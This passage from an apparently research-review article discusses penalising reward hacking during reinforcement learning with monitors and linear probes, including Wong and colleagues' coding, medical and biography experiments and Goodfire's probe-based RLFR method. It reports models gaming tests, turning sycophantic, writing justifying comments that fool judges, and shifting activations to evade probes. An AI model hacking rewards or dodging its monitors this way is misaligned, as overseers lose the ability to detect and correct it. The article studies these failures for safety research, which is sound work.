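Whether a penalty can work depends partly on simple arithmetic. Let t be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags, P the penalty, and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. With the same task rewards as before (0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing), and assuming that every attempt compiles and every hack works, the average rewards are

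hack: 3.5 − tP

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − fP

If a monitor is 90% accurate and its errors are random, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1. A penalty of 3.0 then reduces the average reward for a hack to 0.8, the figure Wong and colleagues give. They give about 1.25 for an honest attempt, based on a 35% success rate around the time hacking breaks out. The formula also gives 1.25 (0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3).

The paper's explanation of the second figure, 1.25, is slightly wrong, however. It describes the penalty as falling on 10% of *correct* attempts, which would give about 1.45. The figure of 1.25 requires penalising 10% of all honest attempts, including those that fail. A monitor made by flipping labels at random does this, so 1.25 is the right figure. Honesty yields more reward in either case.

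Comparing the two formulas shows that honesty pays more when

(t − f) · P > 3(1 − s)

The left side is the expected extra penalty for a hack, and the right side is the extra task reward it earns. For a penalty of 3.0, the inequality simplifies to s > 1 − (t − f). The table applies it to the monitors in the November study, using their error rates from before training.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged (t) | Honest attempts flagged (f) | Honesty pays if it succeeds more than |
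|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 20% of the time |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 36% of the time |
| General deception probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 59% of the time |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 60% of the time |
| Simulated, 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Never |

At the start of training, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the problems. With the 90% monitor, hacking and honest attempts therefore earned about the same reward at first, and chance could determine which became more common. This may be why only one of the three December runs with this monitor hacked.

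The averages also leave out differences between problems. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so hacking can still earn more reward than honest attempts on problems the model almost never solves. After the December runs, the researchers suggested that a larger penalty would help. With the 90% monitor, a penalty above 3.75 makes hacking earn less on average than an honest attempt, even on problems the model can't solve at all. But a penalty that large also does more harm whenever the monitor wrongly flags an honest attempt.

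### Random and exploitable errors

By this arithmetic, the judge should have done clearly better than the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, and the deception probe should have roughly matched it. But the simulated monitor matched or beat both at suppressing hacking and preserving coding ability, probably because the model can exploit a real monitor's errors.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the response is really good or bad. It is systematic if its chance also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce that property, but it can't do anything to bring about a random error.

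If the judge missed hacks at random, it would flag 67% of them regardless of style, and the average hack would earn about 1.5, roughly the same as an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success. But if it flags only 5% of hacks written in a certain style, a hack in that style earns 3.35 on average, far more than an honest attempt. Training can then shift the model towards the hacks that the judge misses, as with the lies in the SOLiD experiments.

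Research on graders has found the same dependence on the type of error. In controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic grader errors sometimes only delayed training and sometimes made it level off early or collapse, depending on which outputs the grader misjudged. The overall error rate was not enough to predict the outcome. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies tasks where a monitor can detect only some kinds of hack. Penalising the detectable kinds led models to use undetectable ones at a high rate. The researchers chose tasks with this property, so the result shows that this substitution can happen, but not how common it is.

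Wong and colleagues had language models search the hacks from their runs for features linked to the judge's mistakes. Under the judge, more hacks came with explanations and printed output that made them look legitimate. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with the judge. Remarks admitting that the code was broken, inefficient or unfinished appeared in 42% of hacks in unmonitored runs but only 6% under the judge, which was better at catching hacks with such remarks. In OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning, a penalty also removed frank statements but not all the cheating. The individual correlations in Wong and colleagues' analysis were small, however, so no single feature explains the judge's failure.

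### Stronger judges

A judge's accuracy before training began was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training. At their chosen thresholds, Qwen3 235B and a more capable model, GLM 5.1, each caught 67% of known hacks, with false positive rates of 3.5% and 4.2%. But models trained with a penalty from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B and roughly 12% before training. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, and the models trained with them hacked less. The researchers present this result as tentative because they tried only four judges.

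Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 seemed more susceptible to comments that justified replacing the tests.

Some of the evasion also worked on judges that weren't used in training. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34% on responses from the same runs. The judges seem to share many weaknesses, though they all used the same instructions, which may have made their mistakes more alike.

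### How strongly to apply a monitor

Wong and colleagues tested three ways of varying how much influence an exploitable monitor has. They set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution, made the threshold stricter or looser, and compared a fixed penalty with screening and with a progressive penalty, which grows with the monitor's score. To put the settings on one scale, they used a ratio they call monitor reward dominance, which is the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged.

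Higher dominance correlated with fewer hacking runs (−0.65). For probes, it also correlated with more representation drift, but much more weakly (−0.24).

Weak penalties did not stop hacking at all. The model took the occasional penalty and did not first learn to evade the monitor. This matches the arithmetic above. With the deception probe at half the usual penalty, honesty would earn more reward on average than hacking only on problems that the model solves at least 79% of the time. At double the usual penalty, the threshold would be 17%.

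The strongest penalties caused a different failure. With a progressive penalty at double weight, four of ten runs degenerated, so that the model produced only wrong answers that scored low on the monitor. This happened because a progressive penalty gives different rewards to attempts that all fail. Suppose two failed attempts get probe scores of 0.1 and 0.4. A fixed penalty with a threshold of 0.48 treats them the same, but a double-weight progressive penalty gives the first 1.8 more reward. On a hard problem, where most attempts fail, the model may then learn mainly to lower its probe score. Only 12 of the study's 670 training runs degenerated, and two of those involved a different reward scheme.

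Screening with a probe caused no measurable drift, but the model still learned to hack by semantic evasion, using hacks that the probe would have missed from the beginning. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

The researchers recommend screening when the detector is a probe, with a loose threshold that catches more hacks but also produces more false positives. A loose threshold can also screen out failed attempts to replace the tests. Screening with perfect labels for full hacks would leave those attempts in.

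### Easier problems

Developers can reduce hacking without changing the monitor by giving the model problems it can solve more often. Wong and colleagues made three training sets of equal size on which the untrained model succeeded 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without any monitor, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delayed it.

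The explanation may be that GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so a hack is reinforced less when more of the other attempts pass. When a hack first appears in a group of 16, its advantage is about +1.7 if three other attempts pass, +1.0 if seven do, and zero if all the others do. Early hacks are rare, so reinforcing each one less makes it more likely that honest solutions become established first.

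Wu and Tang found something similar in one of two models. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, whereas Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still turned to hacking. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Both models started to hack sooner when the limit was lower, which supports the idea that a shortage of honest reward leads models to exploit the loophole. This is also a drawback of the method for developers who want to train on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where honest reward is scarcest.

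### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to their other two tasks. They loosened the monitors' thresholds and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also switched the probes from penalising attempts to screening them, and used a more capable model for the judges.

In the medical task, the model answers patients' questions from an online forum. Each question ends with a suggestion about the answer, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1.0 for matching a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. The hack is sycophancy, or agreeing with a patient who is wrong. A model that always agreed with the patient would earn 0.75 on average without any medical knowledge. This made agreement a very good strategy for Qwen3-4B, which at first answered only about a quarter of the standard training questions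 correctly. The researchers call sycophancy a suboptimal strategy, which is true for a model that knows the right answer.

The original probe didn't reduce sycophancy. The improved probe lowered it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing accuracy.

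The probe succeeded even though it was a poor detector, with an AUROC of only 0.65. Loosening its threshold raised the share of sycophantic answers it caught from 18% to 75%, but it then also flagged 48% of acceptable answers. Screening can evidently work despite many false positives when enough good examples remain. However, the researchers chose this threshold using labelled examples from the medical task, which a developer facing an unknown kind of misbehaviour wouldn't have.

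Probes worked less well on the biography task, where the model invents details to earn more reward. The original probe had no effect, and the improved one reduced hacking by only 9 points. It caught 68% of the hacks in the test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Using easier subjects and screening made the probe slightly less effective here, so the recommendations don't carry over to every task.

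The original judge also failed, but the improved version did much better, reducing hacking by 86.2 points and eliminating it by the study's definition. Both the looser threshold and the stronger judge were necessary.

In a workshop abstract for an earlier version of the study, Wong and colleagues reported that the improved monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The final version reports reductions to pre-training levels for only some interventions, and concludes that none fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance.

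The definition of hacking also makes the biography judge look better than it was. A biography counts as a hack only if the reference text supports fewer than 20% of its claims and it scores above 0.70 for detail. With the improved judge, the average share of supported claims was 32%, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% for a model trained without the extra reward for detail. The judge therefore stopped the extreme padding, but about two-thirds of the claims in the biographies were still unsupported.

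## Rewarding a model with probes on a frozen copy

In the experiments described so far, the detector had to outweigh some other reward that favoured cheating or lying. The interpretability company Goodfire instead tried making the probe's score the main reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to teach a language model to repair its own hallucinations, false statements that it presents as fact. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). A "feature" is a concept that the model's activations represent, such as whether a claim is true.

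The method is meant to save money on fact-checking. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but checking the facts in a long answer takes an expert or a language model with web search. A model's activations carry some information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states it confidently, so a probe that reads them might replace the fact-checker during training.

### How the method works

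Prasad and colleagues gave about 21,000 questions to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. The questions called for long, fact-filled answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out every claim that could be false and checked each one with web search. Of about 5 million claims, it found support for 65%, judged 23% false or unsupported, and couldn't decide on the rest. The average answer contained about 65 claims, of which 15 were false.

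The researchers fitted probes to these labels, and to Gemini's grades of attempted repairs. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and a localisation probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and flags those that score at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short continuation that does so. In one example, it had written that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, and it corrected the number to seven.
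4. Another probe grades the repair. Retractions and corrections have separate probes, because a retraction only has to identify the doubtful claim and withdraw it, while a correction also has to supply a true replacement.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the better repairs more likely. The model writes 32 repairs for each flagged claim, which form a group much as in GRPO.

After training, the same probes can run while the model answers users. When they flag a claim, the model inserts its repair into the answer and continues from there. It can also write several repairs and keep the one with the highest probe score.

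### Accuracy and cost

The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, and the other three probes had 0.88. On the trained model, with repairs inserted into the answers, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims.

Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The cost per repair was about 0.04 cents with the probes, compared with an estimated 3.5 cents with Gemini. These figures leave out the one-off cost of having Gemini label the millions of claims used to build the probes.

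Over the full run of 360 steps, the probes scored nearly 12 million repairs, more than 100 times the number of verdicts in a run of Wong and colleagues' coding experiment. So if the probes held up, infrequent use during training was not the reason.

### What training contributed

Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. The table gives averages over three runs, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The third column subtracts false claims that the model properly repaired and adds true claims that it wrongly withdrew or replaced.

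| Setup | False claims written per answer | False claims left after repairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no probes | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no probes | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Untrained model with probes | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with probes | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model with probes, best of 32 repairs | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

A developer who releases the trained model without the probes therefore gets a reduction of only 10%. This reduction is a by-product, since the reward applied to the repairs and not to the original answers. A developer who runs the probes without training gets a 31% reduction, and combining the probes with training raises it to 57%.

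Prasad and colleagues divide the 58% differently. They attribute 10 points to the trained model's own answers, 13 to the net effect of the repairs themselves, and 35 to the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once a repair appears in the text. This may be because the model no longer builds on the error or because the repair makes it more cautious.

Without inserted repairs, the trained model's answers contained almost as many claims as before training (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), and Gemini preferred them to the untrained model's answers 50.9% of the time.

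As a side effect of training, the share of wrongly flagged true claims that the model stood by fell from 29 to 44% to almost none, because only retractions and corrections could earn points. The trained model wrongly retracts or alters about 0.9 true claims per answer, while it properly repairs about three false ones. In about 3% of answers, a bad repair disrupted the text that followed. When asked about a real US court case, for example, the model said partway through its answer that the case did not exist, and then kept contradicting itself.

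Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results. If it misjudges some kind of claim, the probes learn the same mistake, training rewards it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a different grader would have given stronger evidence.

### Why the copy is frozen

During training, the probes don't read the activations of the model being trained. A copy of the starting model, whose weights never change, reads the same text, and the probes score the copy's activations. If y is a repair, h₀(y) the frozen copy's activations on it, and h_θ(y) those of the trained model with weights θ, then the reward uses

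probe(h₀(y)) and not probe(h_θ(y))

The weights θ can affect this score only through the text y that the model writes. If the model changes its internal representations but writes the same text, its reward stays the same, so the reward does not favour representation evasion.

This makes RLFR resemble ordinary training with a reward model. As a commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) pointed out, a standard reward model is also more or less a probe, since it applies a linear layer to a language model's final activations. As with reward models, the model trained with RLFR can therefore find text that the probe misjudges. The detector in Cundy and Gleave's main experiments also read the starting model's activations, and models still learned to tell lies that it missed. So freezing the copy can't be the whole reason RLFR worked.

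Running the probes on a frozen copy of the model may help keep them usable after training. Prasad and colleagues tested this by having the trained model write 32 repairs for each flagged claim and choosing among them by probe score. About 55% of the chosen repairs were good, whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. With no repairs inserted, the probes that detect false claims still caught 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% of the untrained model's.

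These tests show that the signal survived in the trained model's activations. They can't show whether the model learned to write text that fools the probes, because such text would make the probes wrong about both sets of activations. Gemini's grading of the text itself is better evidence on that question. The share of caught false claims that the model properly repaired rose from 17% to 52% during training.

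Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanies the paper, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing representations. The experiment doesn't support this comparison, because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. None of the paper's main experiments used probes on the trained model's own activations, so they don't show how much difference freezing made.

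### Guards against text that fools the probes

Prasad and colleagues rely partly on the simplicity of their reward probes. A reward model with billions of weights can fit its training labels in many ways, some of which fail on new text. A small probe can only combine information that the language model already represents, so it should have fewer ways to go wrong.

They also use the frozen Gemma model to judge the quality of each repair separately. An unreadable or overlong repair gets −0.2. A repair gets 0 if it is too vague, mentions the correction exercise, or doesn't carry out the action the model chose. A repair that passes these checks gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The researchers also use a KL penalty, but they replace its reference model with the current model every 192 steps.

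These checks should stop the model from earning reward with gibberish that happens to score well. But the judge checks how specific a repair is, not whether it is true, so a false correction that is fluent and specific can still pass. In the paper's examples, one failed correction got a probe score of 0.785, not far below the 0.941 of a successful one.

Retractions need a guard of their own because they are easier than corrections. The researchers multiplied the score of a retraction by 0.65, so that it could earn at most about 0.62. They also subtracted an amount λ from the retraction probe's score, and adjusted it as training went on:

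new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If more than 40% of repairs are retractions, λ rises and retracting earns less reward. The results suggest that the model needed this incentive to correct claims instead of retracting them. After 60 steps, it properly retracted 50% of the false claims that the probes caught and corrected under 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The total was about the same, so the later training mainly made the repairs more useful to a reader.

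### Internal signals that failed as targets

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found that a signal inside a model can predict success and still be a bad target. The experiments used Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot, in a simulator. A sparse autoencoder broke the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success.

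The researchers then had the model propose several short sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest feature score. The chosen sequences had a much higher internal reward than randomly chosen ones. The robot completed the task in one of four trials, the same as with random choices, while the unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four trials are too few to show that selecting by feature score hurt performance, but the higher internal reward brought no visible benefit, even though nobody had trained the model to exploit it.

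A student project at Stanford provides minor evidence of the same kind. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A linear probe could tell correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to select the best of 16 answers raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. When they used the probe's score as the only reward, the score rose to 0.99 over 100 steps while accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32.

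In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the model learned to write in the style of a correct solution, but its arithmetic was usually wrong. All its answers contained at least three of seven stock elements, such as "step by step" and claims to have verified the result, compared with 15% of answers from a model trained on whether its answers were actually correct. The probe had learned from examples in which this style accompanied correct answers.

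Yeung and Ramaswamy say the model their probe read was frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in every round, so their setup lacked the protection of Goodfire's fixed copy. A probe on a fixed copy might have been fooled too, because the stock phrases were in the text. Their probe was also simpler than Goodfire's, which suggests that simplicity offers limited protection when the training examples mix style with substance.

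The failure disappeared when the probe's score was multiplied by the score of a program that checks the arithmetic, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. Goodfire's quality checks can't replace that program, since they don't test for truth. A developer who can easily check whether answers are true also has much less need for a probe.

### Whether hallucination is an easy case

In the student project, a model that couldn't solve an arithmetic problem had no honest way to earn a high reward. But in RLFR, a model that doesn't know a fact can always retract the claim, and under Goodfire's rules a good retraction earned up to 0.62, about two-thirds of the maximum for a correction (before any deduction of λ). In Wong and colleagues' coding task, by comparison, a hack earned seven times as much as an honest attempt that failed the tests.

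Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who also worked on Wong and colleagues' study, gives a general reason why this should matter, which is that training tends to favor the easiest way to do well. A detector has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well, but if there is another way, the detector only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn. The early results fit this explanation well, since the model learned to retract half of the caught claims within 60 steps.

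Hallucination was also easy because, unlike in the coding experiments, no other part of the reward encouraged the unwanted behaviour. The model could therefore gain only a higher probe score by fooling the probe.

Hallucination also usually reflects a lack of knowledge, while a model that deceives may know the truth and have learned that concealing it is rewarded. For these reasons, RLFR's success is weak evidence about whether a frozen probe would remain reliable as a reward against deception or cheating. Prasad and colleagues next want to apply the method to sycophancy and overlong answers. Sycophancy would be a much better test if another part of the reward favoured agreeing with the user.

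### The argument over Goodfire's approach

On February 5, 2026, Goodfire announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The same day, it published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, on "intentional design", its plan to use interpretability to control what models learn. McGrath concedes that a model will learn to fool a probe if a developer simply trains through it. But he argues that details such as running the probe on a frozen copy can prevent this, and that ruling out the whole approach too early could cut off useful safety methods.

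Critics soon asked whether this was the "most forbidden technique" that Mowshowitz had warned against. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion, one critic argued that such control is safe only if the developer understands every part of the model, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts that nobody understands.

A more practical objection, from a commenter on Nanda's post, is that developers need a detector they haven't trained against. A developer that trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and activations, but if it trains on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, it has nothing deeper left to check, and the activations may have become misleading too. The commenter also expected AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had shown that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the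 wrong side.

Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, so if linear probes fail, more complex probes or other methods may still work. Nanda also argued that all training optimises some imperfect measure, and saw no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations. Some properties may also be easier to specify through activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. Nanda wants researchers to study what happens when models are trained this way, but doesn't claim that companies should do it with leading models. Another defender compared the idea to human compassion, which responds to what we believe about a distant friend's suffering. The brain thus seems to reward certain internal states, yet people don't learn to evade their compassion as they age.

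To address the problem of checking, McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs fast tools such as probes, while a final test can use slow and thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. McGrath admits that this is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. But many tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so a change that defeats one may defeat others. RLFR provides little evidence on this, because it tested only whether its own probes still worked.

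The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of Goodfire's founders, the company acknowledges that its techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on leading models today. McGrath's chief critic in the LessWrong discussion *themanxloiner's shortform* supports research into how large the effects are. The two sides mostly disagree about whether Goodfire can be trusted to do that research.

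The critic thought Goodfire's main offer was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, and doubted that investors would value the company so highly unless it planned to help train leading models. McGrath called the leading AI companies terrible customers, because there are few of them and they could easily build the technology themselves. Nanda thought that training on interpretability was one of several directions for Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, which McGrath confirmed. The critic also objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn of problems. McGrath replied that these agreements were no longer part of the standard paperwork.

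But McGrath declined to promise never to sell to those companies. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, and a good training method would be useless if nobody used it on the models that matter. McGrath would endorse its use on a leading model only after finding a strong solution for separating training from testing. This condition is meaningful, but Goodfire would profit from deciding that it had been met. The company's post about RLFR now ends by advertising Silico, a product for finding unwanted behaviour in models and making "targeted interventions to improve performance".

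## Telling evasion from real improvement

When a detector's scores fall during training, the model may have stopped misbehaving. It may also have switched to misbehaviour that the detector always missed (semantic evasion), or its activations may have changed so that the same text now scores lower (representation evasion). A developer can't tell these three cases apart from the detector's scores alone, so each needs a separate measurement. Wong and colleagues made these measurements in the coding task where the model can replace the tests, and their results have started a dispute about why activations change.

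### Three measurements

To find out whether behaviour has improved, a developer has to check it without relying on the detector. In the coding task, the researchers could run the real tests. Other tasks have no such tests, and their labels may contain errors. For medical advice, a language model compared each answer with a physician's, and people agreed with the model 96% of the time in a blind check of 50 answers. For biographies, another model checked claims against Wikipedia, and agreement was 88.5%.

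The check also has to be independent of the monitor. In the medical task, Qwen3 235B labelled the answers and was also the first judge the researchers used as a monitor. It had the physician's answer only when labelling, so its labels should be more reliable than its verdicts as a monitor, but the two could still share mistakes.

A developer who can't label everything should label a random sample of the attempts the detector didn't flag, because evasion would show up there. If a sample of 200 contains no cheating, the true share of cheats among all unflagged attempts is probably below 1.5%.

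If the labels show that the model still cheats but the detector now misses it, the developer can run the trained model's text through a saved copy of the starting model and apply the original probe to that copy's activations. If the probe misses the cheats there too, the text alone is enough to explain the failure, so this is semantic evasion. The test needs labels because an honest answer and a cheat that the probe has always misjudged both get low scores.

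Representation drift is the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the starting model's activations for the same text. Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the change in the weights. Developers can measure drift throughout training because it requires no labels, only running the text through both models.

The measurements fit together in a simple identity. Let s₀(y) be the probe's score when the starting model processes text y, and s_θ(y) its score when the trained model does. Then

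change in average score = [average s₀ on new text − average s₀ on old text] + average of (s_θ − s₀) on new text

The part in square brackets covers real improvement and semantic evasion, which only labels can separate. The last part is representation drift.

Here is an invented example. A model cheats on half of its attempts at the start. After training with a probe penalty, the developer finds the following:

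| Text | Activations | Share of cheats | Average score, cheats | Average score, honest attempts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's | Starting model's | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Trained model's | Starting model's | 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Trained model's | Trained model's | 40% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The overall average has fallen by 0.32. Less frequent cheating alone would have lowered it from 0.50 to 0.44, so real improvement accounts for 0.06. The original probe also scores the remaining cheats as more innocent, which lowers the average from 0.44 to 0.36, so semantic evasion accounts for 0.08. Drift accounts for the other 0.18. (The split would differ slightly if the developer counted the changes in another order.) A developer who saw only the overall averages might think that cheating had fallen by almost two-thirds, when it had fallen by a fifth.

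The last two rows would be identical with a judge that reads only text, or with a probe that runs on a frozen copy of the model as in Goodfire's method.

### Drift in the coding experiments

Wong and colleagues measured drift in penalty runs with both of their probes, the general deception probe and the in-domain probe built from earlier hacks.

| Runs | Average drift | 95% confidence interval | Did hacking take over? |
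|---|---|---|---|
| General probe, usual penalty | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 | In most runs |
| In-domain probe, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 | No, the probe suppressed it |
| In-domain probe, the seeds it was built from | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 | No |
| Runs that collapsed into useless answers under a probe | −0.62 | −0.80 to −0.45 | No |

These are large changes on a scale from 0 to 1. The general probe's threshold was 0.48, so a drop of 0.24 would turn a clear flag at 0.70 into a pass at 0.46.

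The collapsed runs give the clearest examples. One model answered a programming problem with a function that returned its input. The probe scored this answer 0.03 on the trained model's activations. The drift was −0.65, so the same code would have scored about 0.68 on the starting model's activations.

The in-domain results are harder to interpret. The probe was the same in both sets of runs, and the seed mainly changes the order of the training problems, yet drift was large on seven seeds and absent on the other three. The researchers conclude that a probe must target a run's representations very specifically to prevent evasion entirely. That may be right, but the conclusion is based on only three runs. Few developers could also afford to do a large training run just to build a probe, then repeat the run with it.

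Another run shows why a developer should measure drift even when the model behaves well. This run used the general probe with a loose threshold, and the model never hacked. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of attempts, all wrongly. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and the average drift was about −0.2. The probe had therefore become more accurate on the run's own attempts, but it caught only 48% of known hacks from other runs, down from 89%. If the model had found a loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

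Neither the outputs nor the flags revealed this. Labelling the run's own attempts wouldn't have helped, since they contained no hacks for the detector to miss. The developer has to measure drift or periodically run a set of known hacks through the trained model.

### When evasion appears

In the penalty runs that ended in hacking, semantic evasion came first. The model learned hacks that the probe would have missed even at the start of training. Drift began only after hacking had become the model's dominant behaviour.

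Measuring drift only once can therefore mislead. A developer who measured it just as hacking took over would have found little and might have concluded that the probe was intact, but the probe later lost much of its accuracy. A developer who measured it only in the final model would have found a lot and might have wrongly concluded that drift caused the hacking. The hacks were already getting past the probe before its scores on identical text fell.

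The right fix depends on the order of events. If the hacking began with cheats that the probe had never recognised, the probe needed better training examples or a looser threshold from the start, and preventing drift would not have fixed that weakness.

Some changes also appear during training and disappear before it ends. Wong and colleagues had probes at five of the model's 36 layers but penalised the score at only one, layer 22. In one run, scores for the same text rose at layer 35 early in training, then fell back when drift began at layer 22. After training, drift was on average strong at layer 22, weaker at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while scores at layers 27 and 35 had risen slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that the evasion is mostly local to the monitored layer, though training may have affected the rest of the network along the way.

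### What a penalty can and can't push on

The mathematics of reinforcement learning limits how a penalty can cause drift. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes response y, T(y) the task reward, s_θ(y) the probe's score and P the size of the penalty. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · [T(y) − P · s_θ(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. (For a fixed penalty with a threshold, replace the score with 1 or 0.) The weights appear twice, in the probability of the text and in the score that the text receives. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

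∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(y) · [T(y) − P · s_θ(y)] − P · Σ π_θ(y) · ∇s_θ(y)

Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, both sums are averages over responses that the model samples:

∇J = E[(T(y) − P · s_θ(y)) · ∇log π_θ(y)] − P · E[∇s_θ(y)]

The first average is the policy gradient, the only part that methods such as GRPO estimate (with the advantage in place of the raw reward). In this term, the score only scales the contribution of each sampled text. The second average measures how the score of the *same* text would change if the model's weights changed. Training through the detector includes this term, but ordinary reinforcement learning leaves it out because it treats the reward as a constant.

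If a small change to the weights alters the activations but leaves the probability of every response unchanged, ∇log π_θ(y) has no component in that direction for any y. A penalty of any size therefore doesn't push the weights in that direction, apart from small distortions that the optimiser can introduce. In this sense, a reward penalty puts no direct pressure on activations.

All 16 rollouts in a group come from the same weights, so two identical responses would get identical scores, and the penalty can only favour one text over another.

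Screening removes flagged attempts from the same term. Wong and colleagues still applied the KL penalty to those attempts to keep the total comparable with other runs.

Indirect pressure remains because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. When training makes one text more probable, it also changes how the model processes other texts. For a small step of size η, the probe's score on some fixed text y′ changes by approximately

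η · E[A(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) · ∇s_θ(y′)]

where A(y) is the advantage of the sampled text y. The product of the two gradients shows whether making y more probable also raises or lowers the score on y′. A penalty gives low-scoring texts a higher advantage. If learning to write such texts tends to lower the probe's score on other texts as well, the penalty will cause drift, even though no part of the update aims at it. This seems plausible, since the activations that a probe reads may also influence which words the model writes next.

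But the formula contains an advantage term even without a penalty. The task reward alone can reinforce hacks, and learning to write hacks can also change the probe's scores. So the derivation rules out one cause of drift but leaves at least two others.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies side effects of this kind with the Price equation, which biologists use to explain why a trait becomes more or less common in a population. The general equation has one term for the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and another for changes in the trait between parents and offspring. If the trait is a probe's score, the first term describes which texts become more common, and the second is representation drift. The identity given earlier is another form of this equation.

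The paper first tested the idea with GRPO on a policy that was a table of probabilities, with no neural network. Reward depended on an action's quality, and the trait was only correlated with quality. Positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones rarer, closely following the equation. A table has no activations that could drift, so this result illustrates only the covariance part. The paper also applies the equation to small language models, measuring traits in their outputs and activations.

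A low probe score can be a trait of this kind. A penalty deliberately rewards low scores, but they may also correlate with reward by accident, for example if the hacks that work best happen to get low scores.

### The dispute over the cause of drift

Wong and colleagues note earlier work showing that models rewarded directly for escaping probes can learn to escape some of them. They claim that an ordinary penalty, combined with a normal task reward, is also enough to teach representation evasion. This contradicts a study from earlier in 2026. According to a review post from that year, the study found that drift also occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning and that a probe penalty does not increase it.

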